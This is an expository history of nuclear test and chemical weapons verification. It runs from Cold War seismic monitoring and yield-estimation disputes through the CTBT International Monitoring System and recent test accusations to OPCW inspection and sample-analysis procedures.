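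So the stations could help confirm that the Soviet Union was not testing, but they could not measure any tests it did conduct. Distant stations could already have detected any ordinary test of more than a few kilotons during the moratorium. The new stations were likely to lower that limit a great deal, and the NRDC expected the borehole instruments to detect explosions of a few tons at the test site.

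The stations' political effect came mainly from their existence. On 8 August 1986, a month after the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for one year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. This was the first binding moratorium it had passed. The NRDC credited the project with winning over moderates such as Les Aspin, who saw it as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, helped to prepare the measure. The timing and Paine's role support the NRDC's claim, although the organisation was judging its own work and the House had other reasons to oppose Reagan's policy.

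The vote did not stop any tests. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Congress did not enact a moratorium until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The Soviet position did change, but less suddenly than it seemed to. In 1979, according to *The politics of verification*, Moscow had accepted an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk, near the capital. Washington then withheld the equipment under export controls imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1986, foreign scientists were present near the test site itself for the first time. Private contacts also made possible a more permanent arrangement. In 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to build a larger network, with about 20 stations planned in the Soviet Union. The network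 ran alongside the official multinational trials described in the next section.

### Was the Soviet Union breaking the 150-kiloton limit?

The administration said it was promoting CORRTEX because seismology could not show whether the Soviet Union was obeying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which neither country had ratified but both had promised to respect.

The limit of 150 kilotons had little to do with seismology. The head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the figure overnight because the secretary of defence insisted on at least 150. Distant stations could easily detect an explosion of any of these sizes, but it was hard to estimate the yield closely enough to tell whether it was over the limit.

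Analysts measured the body-wave magnitude, *mb*, and converted it to a yield with a formula of this form:

*mb* = A + B log Y + bias

Y is the yield in kilotons, and analysts find A and B from past explosions of known size. The Americans relied mainly on tests in Nevada, where the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of the energy of P-waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is cooler and lets more of that energy through, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. This difference is the bias, and an analyst who ignores it will overestimate the size of the Soviet bomb.

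The United States kept its values for A and B secret, but plausible numbers show how large the error could be. If the bias is 0.35 magnitude units and B is 0.75, the estimate of log Y is too high by 0.35/0.75, or about 0.467. The estimated yield is then too high by a factor of 10^0.467, or about 2.9.

| Bias the analyst corrects for | Bias left over | Yield inflated by | Estimate for a true 150 kt |
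|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 2.9 | About 440 kt |
| Half | 0.175 | 1.7 | About 260 kt |
| All | 0 | 1.0 | 150 kt |

A bias of 0.35 is not an extreme assumption, since the magnitudes given earlier for one-kiloton explosions at the two test sites differ by about 0.5. American officials had also seen the effect on their own territory in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the announced figure.

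When the two countries began observing the treaty in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests reported several well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for bias, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. The panel wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet explosions, and its caution made false alarms more likely. With the numbers in the table, a Soviet test would have had to stay below about 88 kilotons to appear legal.

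From the early 1980s until 1990, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, people who suspected cheating put the yields of the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 at 260 to 800 kilotons, but the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that all seven were close to 150 kilotons and nearly identical in size. The similarity is good evidence of compliance, because a government that ignored the limit would have had little reason to stop at the same size each time. Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) that the treaty had held back the development of Soviet warheads.

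Seismic estimates also had random error. American officials described it as a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, and was just as likely to appear larger than 600 kilotons. A government that cheated repeatedly would need the same luck each time. An uncorrected bias, by contrast, affects every test in the same direction, and analysts can remove it only by comparing their estimates with tests of known yield.

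These criticisms come from *The politics of verification*, by Paine and Gregory van der Vink. Paine had joined the NRDC, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress that administration officials had attacked. Their statistical point is correct whatever their stake in the dispute, and anyone can check it with a table of the normal distribution.

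### The Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX measures an explosion at close range. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They use the rate at which the cable shortens to measure the speed of the shock wave and calculate the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, which depended on precise knowledge of the rock and the cable's position, since an error of one metre could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also requires the other country's cooperation before the test, so it cannot detect a secret one.

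In 1988 the two governments agreed to try both methods on two nuclear explosions, one at each country's test site. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada to watch the American test. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The State Department insisted that the explosion had complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that distant Soviet seismometers, which the Americans considered unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons.

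The two results do not conflict, because with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is consistent with a true yield anywhere from about 125 to 212 kilotons. The episode showed the Americans what it was like to face the accusation, since a legal test close to the limit will sometimes appear to exceed it.

The experiment showed that each side would let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, which neither had allowed before. It also gave each government an explosion of known size at the other's site, which it could use to calibrate its seismic estimates. Two explosions were too few to show which method was more accurate. The US government refused to publish the data from the Soviet test, although the Soviet government reportedly had no objection. Better public evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past explosions. A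 station in Norway had recorded four of the recent ones, and its seismic readings agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy the administration claimed for CORRTEX. This comparison assumes the yields were reported honestly.

In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration stopped referring to "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, with new rules that allowed both methods.

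The evidence supports a smaller role for the scientists than some accounts give them. Gronlund credits von Hippel, Velikhov, Sagdeev and especially Cochran with proposing the joint experiment, and says a few scientists were responsible for ratification. In *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the NRDC project, Amramina and Pilipenko similarly claim that the scientists got the talks moving again. But Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see a CORRTEX measurement in April 1986, before the NRDC had signed anything in Moscow, and the three participants do not claim credit for the joint experiment in their own 2026 account. Their stations probably made it easier for Soviet officials to accept foreigners at a test site, but the American government wanted the experiment for its own reasons. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues valued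 CORRTEX because the time spent on it would delay a complete ban.

### A warhead on a cruiser

Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty to limit American ship-launched cruise missiles, which could reach Moscow from waters near Europe. The Americans refused, arguing that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without an intrusive inspection.

Cochran and Velikhov agreed in 1988 to test this claim. With Gorbachev's support, Velikhov borrowed a Soviet missile cruiser, the *Slava*, for one day. On 5 July 1989, in the Black Sea, its crew loaded a nuclear-armed cruise missile into a launcher. A Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector strapped to its side then flew past, and the detector picked up the warhead from up to 70 metres away. The neutrons came from plutonium-240, which is present in small amounts in weapons plutonium and emits them as its atoms split spontaneously.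 On deck, Cochran and the physicist Steve Fetter used an American instrument to measure the warhead's gamma rays.

The experiment disproved the claim that detection without boarding was impossible in principle. The conditions were favourable, though, because the operators knew the ship carried a warhead and the crew was not trying to hide it. A navy that wanted to cheat could shield a warhead with neutron-absorbing material, so a ship that gave no signal could still carry nuclear weapons. The Soviet physicists later told the Americans that they had already flown the system over US ships.

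Velikhov used other visits to answer American accusations. In 1987 he took members of Congress and NRDC scientists to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, unsuitable for directing a missile defence. But the ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, so the visit did not clear the Soviet Union of a violation. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

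### Did the scientists change policy?

Political scientists have offered two main accounts of how scientists might have influenced arms control. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that American arms control began with an epistemic community, a network of experts who share knowledge, standards of proof and a policy aim. In his account, these experts developed their ideas at home, the American government chose some of them as its negotiating position, and the ideas then spread to the Soviets. The experts' career paths fit this account, since Jerome Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger all took part in an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960 and later advised presidents.

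Matthew Evangelista puts more weight on cross-border networks and on how scientists in each country gained access to those in power. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave a few of them privileged access, so one adviser could have a large effect. American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. This could explain why Velikhov got the stations approved in six weeks, while American opponents of testing needed six years to get from the House vote to a law. Evangelista names other causes too, including the rough equality of the two arsenals and the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy.

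A sceptic would say that leaders used scientists when it already suited them. Some Western critics went further and called scientists who campaigned for arms control unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The resolution of July 1986 is strong evidence for the sceptic's milder claim. Gorbachev had announced his moratorium almost a year earlier, the stations helped him promote it, and his party planned the publicity on the day the Americans arrived. When Cochran asked for something Gorbachev did not want to give, he was refused.

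The speed of approval in Moscow therefore does not help to choose between Evangelista and the sceptic, since a leader who already wanted the stations would also have approved them quickly. The date of the moratorium does not settle the matter either, because Velikhov was already close to Gorbachev when it began. Cases where scientists and leaders initially disagreed are more useful. If a leader changed position after hearing the scientists, and his own officials recorded their argument as the reason, that would count against the sceptic. Missile defence is the most promising case, because the Soviet scientists themselves at first favoured it. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, claims that they later persuaded the leadership to play down such defences in the 1970s and 1980s. But the systems were also expensive and easy to defeat, and a leader could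 have given them up for those reasons without any influence from Pugwash. Kraft and colleagues note that many of the documents that might settle such questions are still classified.

Gorbachev wanted to show that a test ban could be verified, but the private stations were the scientists' idea. A scientist also proposed the later sale of Soviet warhead uranium. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that his country dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The Soviet Union was close to bankruptcy, so Mikhailov was receptive, but neither government seems to have had the plan before Neff suggested it. Neff then published the idea in the *New York Times*, and officials and senators took it up. By 2013 the resulting deal had used up 500 tons of weapons-grade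 uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion, according to von Hippel and colleagues.

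## The worldwide monitoring system for nuclear tests

The private American stations in Kazakhstan showed that Soviet officials could tolerate foreign seismometers, but Moscow could and did order the Americans to switch them off. Verifying a ban on every country's tests required a permanent network whose records all governments could read. Seismologists in Geneva had been designing one since 1976, ten years before the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

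### A committee without a treaty

*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by an Italian member of the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), traces the idea for the group to two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. In July 1973 seismologists presented papers at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, the main forum for arms control talks among many countries. Experts had met there at intervals for years, but Dahlman and Israelsson concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working monitoring system. They wanted a standing group with clear instructions from governments, and the conference created the GSE on 22 July 1976.

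Governments appointed the group's members and asked them to specify a worldwide set of seismic stations, the links for sending data, and the centres that would analyse it. The experts did not have to say whether the resulting system would be good enough for a treaty. The Soviet Union and most of its allies missed the first session but had joined by the following summer. The group held 45 sessions in 20 years, and for most of that time no test ban seemed close.

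The Group of Scientific Experts lasted partly because of how it handled disagreement. Members approved the main text of the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) by consensus, but put studies by individual countries in appendices that nobody else had to endorse. In March 1986 some delegations argued that the work was "organically linked" with progress towards a treaty, while others said that such matters lay outside the group's technical responsibilities. The group recorded both views and proposed dates for its next session (Conference on Disarmament, 1986).

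The experts also put off the question most likely to divide them. Their mandate covered identifying seismic events as well as detecting them, yet in 1991 they acknowledged that they had not begun to study identification. Calling a tremor an explosion could amount to accusing a country of a nuclear test, unlike reporting its time and place. Rivals may have cooperated because so little was at stake, since agreeing on message formats is much easier than agreeing on inspections. Still, the formats and much of the network already existed when governments finally wanted a treaty.

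### Three trials

The group distinguished two kinds of data. Level I data are a few numbers that describe each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. Level II data are the recorded waveforms, which take up far more space. In the 1970s most countries could send only Level I data, which went by telex over the network that the World Meteorological Organization used for weather reports.

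The first large trial, in late 1984, tested whether numbers read from seismic records were enough to run a worldwide exchange. For two months, staff at 75 stations in 37 countries sent these numbers to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, which compiled lists of events. The weather network carried the messages without errors in many parts of the world, and most of the procedures worked. But the stations were so unevenly spread that some branches of the weather network went untested. Analysts who received only numbers also could not check how someone else had read the record, and the delegations in Geneva had disagreed over such readings in 1959. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms, and the group agreed the next year to try it.

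In the second trial, from April to June 1991, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days. Four centres, now including one in Canberra, analysed the data in parallel and then tried to reconcile their results. This went less well, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four centres. The bulletins usually came out a day or two after the seven-day deadline, and a few were more than two weeks late. Larger earthquakes, which should line up along the edges of the Earth's plates, were scattered around them on the map.

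More than half of the 65,000 reported signals also could not be matched to any event. Before analysts can locate a tremor, they have to work out which signals at different stations came from it, a step called association. The doubtful Alaskan record of the Rainier test had raised the same problem. Association was harder in 1991 because the network was uneven. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up quarry blasts too small for distant stations to confirm.

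The group responded by replacing the four centres with one. Parallel centres were politically attractive because neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysts, but they had produced different answers. The group also stopped building its network from whatever stations countries offered. Instead, it planned about 50 high-quality primary stations that would send data continuously and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations that would supply records on request.

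The third trial began on 1 January 1995, while governments were negotiating the treaty. Their negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required them to take the group's work into account. Sixty countries took part in the trial. A single centre in Arlington, Virginia, with staff from many of those countries, analysed the data and sent the results to all participants.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996) concluded that one centre could handle the expected volume and publish a daily bulletin. It also listed serious weaknesses. The methods for estimating depth and magnitude, which analysts use to recognise earthquakes, needed work. The software reported too many events that had never happened. The system needed better protection against tampering and more backup equipment, and the group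 doubted that the internet was secure or reliable enough for a treaty.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, a few weeks after the group's last session. By then, 32 of the 50 primary stations and 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations planned for the treaty were taking part in the trial. The Arlington centre kept running until February 2000 and catalogued 99,212 events, more than 50 a day. Its successor in Vienna took over the software, and many of the group's members went to work on the new system.

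### What the stations sense

The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and about nine-tenths of them now operate. Together they form the International Monitoring System.

| Type of station | Number planned | What it senses | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground | Underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean | Underwater explosions |
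| Infrasound | 60 | Air pressure waves too low in pitch to hear | Explosions in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also measure xenon gas | Radioactive particles and gas | Showing that an explosion was nuclear |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations can cover the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres through deep water with little loss. The radionuclide stations pump air through filters and measure the radiation from the particles caught in them. Xenon needs separate equipment because it is a gas that hardly reacts with anything. For the same reason, it can seep up through cracks in the rock after an underground test, while the particles stay below.

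The analysis in Vienna follows the sequence that the experts tried out in Arlington:

1. Software picks out signals from the continuous records of the primary stations.
2. It looks for signals at different stations that could have come from one event, and calculates the time and place that fit them best.
3. It requests records from auxiliary stations near that place and revises the estimate.
4. Human analysts correct the list, discard false events, and publish a bulletin with the location, depth and magnitude of each event.
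5. The centre screens out events that are clearly natural, for instance because they are too deep or produced strong surface waves.
6. If a radionuclide station finds something unusual, meteorologists use wind records to trace where the air came from.

Small timing errors can make the estimated location of an event inaccurate. P-waves travel at roughly 8 kilometres per second just below the crust, so if they reach a station two seconds earlier than the standard tables predict, an analyst will place the event about 16 kilometres too close to the station. Under the treaty, inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres. From 1999, NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute, led specialists from about 20 countries in correcting the tables for regional differences in the rock.

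### Who decides that a state has cheated

The organisation in Vienna sends the raw data and its own analysis to the member states and leaves them to decide whether a state has broken the treaty. Even a government with few stations of its own can therefore check a superpower's accusation, if it has seismologists who can read the records.

A state that suspects a violation can ask for an explanation or request an on-site inspection. An inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, whose composition is set out in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026). This settles the old dispute over vetoes and annual quotas, because no single country can block an inspection. But the council will exist only once the treaty is in force. Until then, nobody can order an inspection, and a Preparatory Commission, usually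 known as the CTBTO, builds and runs the monitoring network.

### The North Korean tests

North Korea's nuclear tests gave the network its best trial under real conditions. The country announced its first test in advance and carried it out on 9 October 2006, when much of the network was still under construction. The CTBTO measured a magnitude of 4.1, and 22 of its seismic stations recorded the event, some as far away as South America. American intelligence put the yield below 1 kiloton.

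The seismic records showed an explosion but could not show that it was nuclear. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, more than 7,000 kilometres away, measured a slight rise in xenon-133. Half of this isotope decays every five days or so, so only about a sixth of the original amount remained by then. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon-133, so meteorologists had to check whether the wind could have carried the gas from North Korea at the right time. Their calculations were consistent with this.

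North Korea's largest nuclear test, on 3 September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1, so its P-waves were about 100 times as strong as those of the 2006 test. More than 100 stations in the network recorded it. They also recorded a weaker tremor eight and a half minutes later, which seismologists attributed to a collapse at the test site. The network detected no radioactive material that could be firmly linked to the explosion, but South Korea's nuclear safety agency reported traces of xenon-133, which it attributed to the test.

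The network thus detected less radioactive evidence from a much bigger bomb than it had from a small one. How much gas escapes depends on the depth of the explosion, the surrounding rock and how well the tunnel is sealed, so a large yield does not guarantee a leak. The missing gas caused little dispute in 2017 because a magnitude 6.1 seismic event at a known test site had few other plausible explanations, and North Korea had announced the test itself.

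All six North Korean tests were fairly easy cases, since the government declared them and apparently did not try to muffle them. They are strong evidence that the network can detect an ordinary test, even one of less than a kiloton, but they are little help in judging how it would perform against a state trying to hide one.

### The Senate vote and the National Academies

President Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Ratification required a two-thirds majority. Woo and Hoell write in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force* that doubts about verification were an important reason for the rejection. Opponents also feared that American warheads would become unreliable without tests. The monitoring system hardly existed when the senators had to judge it. The third trial was still running, and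 the Vienna network had only a few finished stations.

In a 2002 report, the National Academies concluded that the completed network would reliably detect and identify ordinary explosions in hard rock down to 0.1 kilotons across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa. A country that muffled its tests could hide larger explosions, but the panel judged that the country could not be confident of hiding any above 1 or 2 kilotons.

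A second report, in 2012, could draw on a largely finished network and the records of two North Korean tests. It found that a violator in the same regions would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with the best muffling, to keep the risk of detection under 10 per cent. A government that badly wanted the test might accept more risk. The panel also thought that Russia or China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to field new kinds of strategic weapon outside their past experience, and that such tests would probably be detected.

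The two reports answered much of the technical case made against the treaty in 1999, but the Senate has not voted on it again. Smaller explosions could still help an experienced nuclear power check the safety of a warhead or train its designers. Scientists can estimate these gains, but whether they are tolerable is the same question of adequate verification that divided senators in 1963.

### Accusations without inspections

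Knox counts 187 signatories, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified the treaty. The treaty still has no legal force because 44 listed countries must all ratify it, and nine of them have either not done so or withdrawn their ratification. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory.

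In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. President Putin told his officials to study other countries' tests and recommend whether Russia should prepare its own. By February 2026 Moscow had announced no decision, according to *Как США со ссылкой на Россию и КНР обосновали мощность ядерных тестов*, a report by the Russian news outlet RBC.

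On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and had used decoupling to hide them. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China keeps to its moratorium on testing. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that its monitoring network, which he said can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, had detected no event that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. He said that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

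Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, described the evidence. A monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 near Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. Yeaw said the tremor did not look like an earthquake, and that a mine would have set off a series of blasts instead of a single one. Vesti (2026), a Bulgarian news site, reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, examined satellite images of the tunnels at Lop Nur and found them inconclusive.

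The formula for the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, *mb* = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, gives a rough estimate of the yield for a magnitude of 2.75. If a cavity muffled the explosion, the analyst has to add the lost magnitude back before calculating the yield.

| Assumed explosion | Magnitude removed by the cavity | Calculated yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | 0 | About 5 tonnes |
| In a cavity that weakens the signal tenfold | 1.0 | About 120 tonnes |
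| In a cavity that weakens it seventyfold | 1.85 | About 1,600 tonnes |

These figures are rough, because the rock at Lop Nur may differ and seismologists derived the formula from much larger explosions. Still, they show that the signal is compatible with both the American claim of a test in the hundreds of tons and a single blast of 5 tonnes of conventional explosive. Floyd's statement does not refute the accusation, since a muffled test of the size the Americans claim could fall below what his network reliably detects. On the public evidence, DiNanno's accusation is possible but unproven.

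The charge against Russia is even harder to assess. In its annual compliance report of April 2025, the State Department repeated its claim that Russia had carried out supercritical tests after 1996, but gave no dates, places or yields. In a supercritical test, a nuclear chain reaction grows, if only briefly. The United States conducts only subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium but any chain reaction dies out. The US government holds that the treaty bans every supercritical test, however small, although the text does not define a nuclear explosion.

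Moscow denies the charge. TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* states that when Washington made a similar accusation in 2019, the CTBTO confirmed that Russia was keeping to its moratorium. The organisation has neither the authority nor the means to confirm this. It can report at most that it detected nothing, but a supercritical test may release less energy than the conventional explosives that set it off. If the experimenters seal the test in a steel vessel, its xenon may not reach the air either.

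### Why very small tests remain hard to catch

Nuclear tests become harder to identify as their yield falls. Analysts have to sort through many more earthquakes, along with thousands of mine and quarry blasts. Fewer stations record each event, which makes it harder to locate. The surface waves that best distinguish an earthquake from an explosion become too weak to detect above the background noise. Even when analysts can identify an explosion, they can't tell from the seismic signal whether it was nuclear or chemical. Only radioactive material can confirm that it was nuclear, and a small, deep test may release none.

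More stations close to the test sites and practice with known explosions would help with all but the last of these problems. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used conventional explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test, so that analysts could learn what one looks like. But no seismic network can verify a limit of zero, since some explosions will always be too small to detect.

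Yeaw concludes that the treaty is "a fig leaf", and that the United States would fall intolerably behind if its rivals carried out small tests while it did none. His argument depends on how much military advantage such tests provide. If the 2012 panel was right, they would not give Russia or China a new kind of strategic weapon. The United States also has records from more than 1,000 tests, so a return to testing would probably help less experienced countries more than it would help the United States. Secret tests could still bring some military gain, but the officials who claim to have measured it have not published their evidence.

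Inspectors could examine a suspicious tunnel for traces of radioactivity that never reached a distant station. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant. Until the treaty is in force, inspectors can carry out one at Lop Nur or at Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic, only if China or Russia invites them.

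## Research and inspection under the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, regularly sends inspectors to military sites and ordinary factories in its member states, access that test ban inspectors still lack. The inspectors' main difficulty is dual use, because many industries need lethal chemicals, and the plants that make them could also supply an army.

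### A ban defined by purpose

If the negotiators had banned only a list of substances, a government could have evaded the ban by developing a poison that was not on it. Listing chlorine would also have outlawed a standard way to purify water.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. The treaty text hosted by NTI counts every toxic chemical and its precursors (the ingredients for making it) as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The types and quantities must also fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. The University of Oslo copy of the treaty defines a toxic chemical equally broadly, as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life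 processes, whatever its origin.

Under this rule, chlorine kept for treating water is legal, but a cylinder of chlorine that a soldier intends to drop on a town is a chemical weapon. Inspectors can only judge intent indirectly, by comparing the amount in stock with the amount the stated use requires. A waterworks with a hundred times more chlorine than it could need would have to explain the excess.

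Nobody could inspect every toxic chemical, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit. WFUNA's student guide, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), gives the criteria for the first schedule.

| Schedule | What it lists | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals developed or used mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as research or protection |
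| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some legitimate uses | BZ, an incapacitating agent | Plants must declare them above set amounts and accept inspection |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk and that could serve as weapons or precursors | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Plants must declare output above 30 tonnes a year; inspections start at 200 tonnes |

Chlorine is not listed in any of the schedules, but the general purpose criterion still covers it. The schedules only guide where inspectors should spend their time.

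Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist at the University of Sussex, spent much of his career defending this distinction. In the early 1970s he was a principal author of a six-volume study of chemical and biological warfare for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He urged diplomats to adopt a purpose-based ban, first through Pugwash and later through a research programme he ran with Matthew Meselson. It is hard to credit him with any particular clause, because dozens of delegations worked on the text and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already used a similar rule. After governments had signed, he kept warning them that the ban would no longer restrain new weapons if they treated the schedules as a complete list of what it prohibited.

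### Finland's handbooks

To enforce such a ban, laboratories had to be able to find traces of a weapon in mud or ditch water. Finland, a neutral country without chemical weapons, began working on this problem in 1973, two decades before the treaty, with a research project at the University of Helsinki. In 1994 the project became the Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, or VERIFIN. The Finnish foreign ministry pays for most of its work.

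Nerve agents break down in soil and water, so inspectors who arrive weeks after an attack may find only their breakdown products. The Finnish chemists therefore needed methods for identifying both the agents and these products. The usual method starts with a gas chromatograph, which separates the substances in a mixture by how quickly they pass through a long, thin tube. A mass spectrometer then breaks the molecules of each substance into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. The analyst identifies the substance by comparing its pattern of fragments with the pattern from a known sample.

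Between 1977 and 1994, according to VERIFIN's *Blue Book*, the Finns published 22 handbooks of methods and reference data and presented them at the disarmament talks in Geneva. The handbooks, known as the Blue Books for the colour of their covers, included methods for testing air, soil, water and the solutions that soldiers use for decontamination. *Brief in English* (2000), in the Helsinki student paper Ylioppilaslehti, reports that chemists in Israel, which has never ratified the convention, called them "Blue Bibles". The last of the 22 was a set of recommended procedures, which was later updated. According to OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents*, the updated procedures were meant to guide the laboratories that analyse the organisation's samples. VERIFIN's *The New Blue Book* records that more than 70 authors and reviewers from 22 laboratories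 worked on the 2011 and 2017 editions. The latest edition appeared in 2023.

This early start avoided some of the trouble the seismologists had in Geneva in 1959, because chemists from rival countries agreed on procedures before anyone had to use them to support an accusation. From about 1990 the Finns also organised comparison tests, in which laboratories in several countries analysed identical samples.

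Negotiators could not use analytical methods to predict how an inspection would go at a working factory. A Canadian study, *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987), examined what staff and equipment an inspectorate would need and found this hard to estimate without trial inspections at existing facilities. In the late 1980s governments, including Finland's, began holding such trials at their own chemical plants. Companies worried about trade secrets, and the trials let negotiators find out which records and equipment an inspector had to see.

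### Following one sample

Suppose inspectors suspect that someone has spilled a nerve agent at a factory. A soil sample from the site would go through these steps:

1. The inspectors collect the soil in front of a representative of the host government and record the exact place and time. They also take clean soil of the same type from nearby, to establish the background.
2. If possible, they analyse some of it on the spot. They can set the software to report only chemicals in the OPCW's own database, so they do not learn the factory's other secrets.
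3. They divide the rest, leave a portion with the host government if it wants one, and close the containers with numbered seals that show any tampering. Everyone who handles a container afterwards signs for it.
4. The OPCW's laboratory near The Hague checks the seals, divides the soil again, and prepares two companions for each portion. One is a blank, which contains no relevant chemical. The other is a control, to which the laboratory has added a chemical it knows.
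5. At least two outside laboratories receive all three. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, confirms that the containers arrive without any indication of which is which.
6. The laboratories report separately, and only then does the OPCW compare their findings with its key.

If a laboratory finds nerve agent in the blank, a sample prepared without any, this suggests contamination in the laboratory. Meselson suspected laboratory contamination in the yellow rain dispute. If the laboratory finds nothing in the control, a sample with agent added, its methods were not sensitive enough, and a negative result for the real soil is weak evidence that the soil contained no agent.

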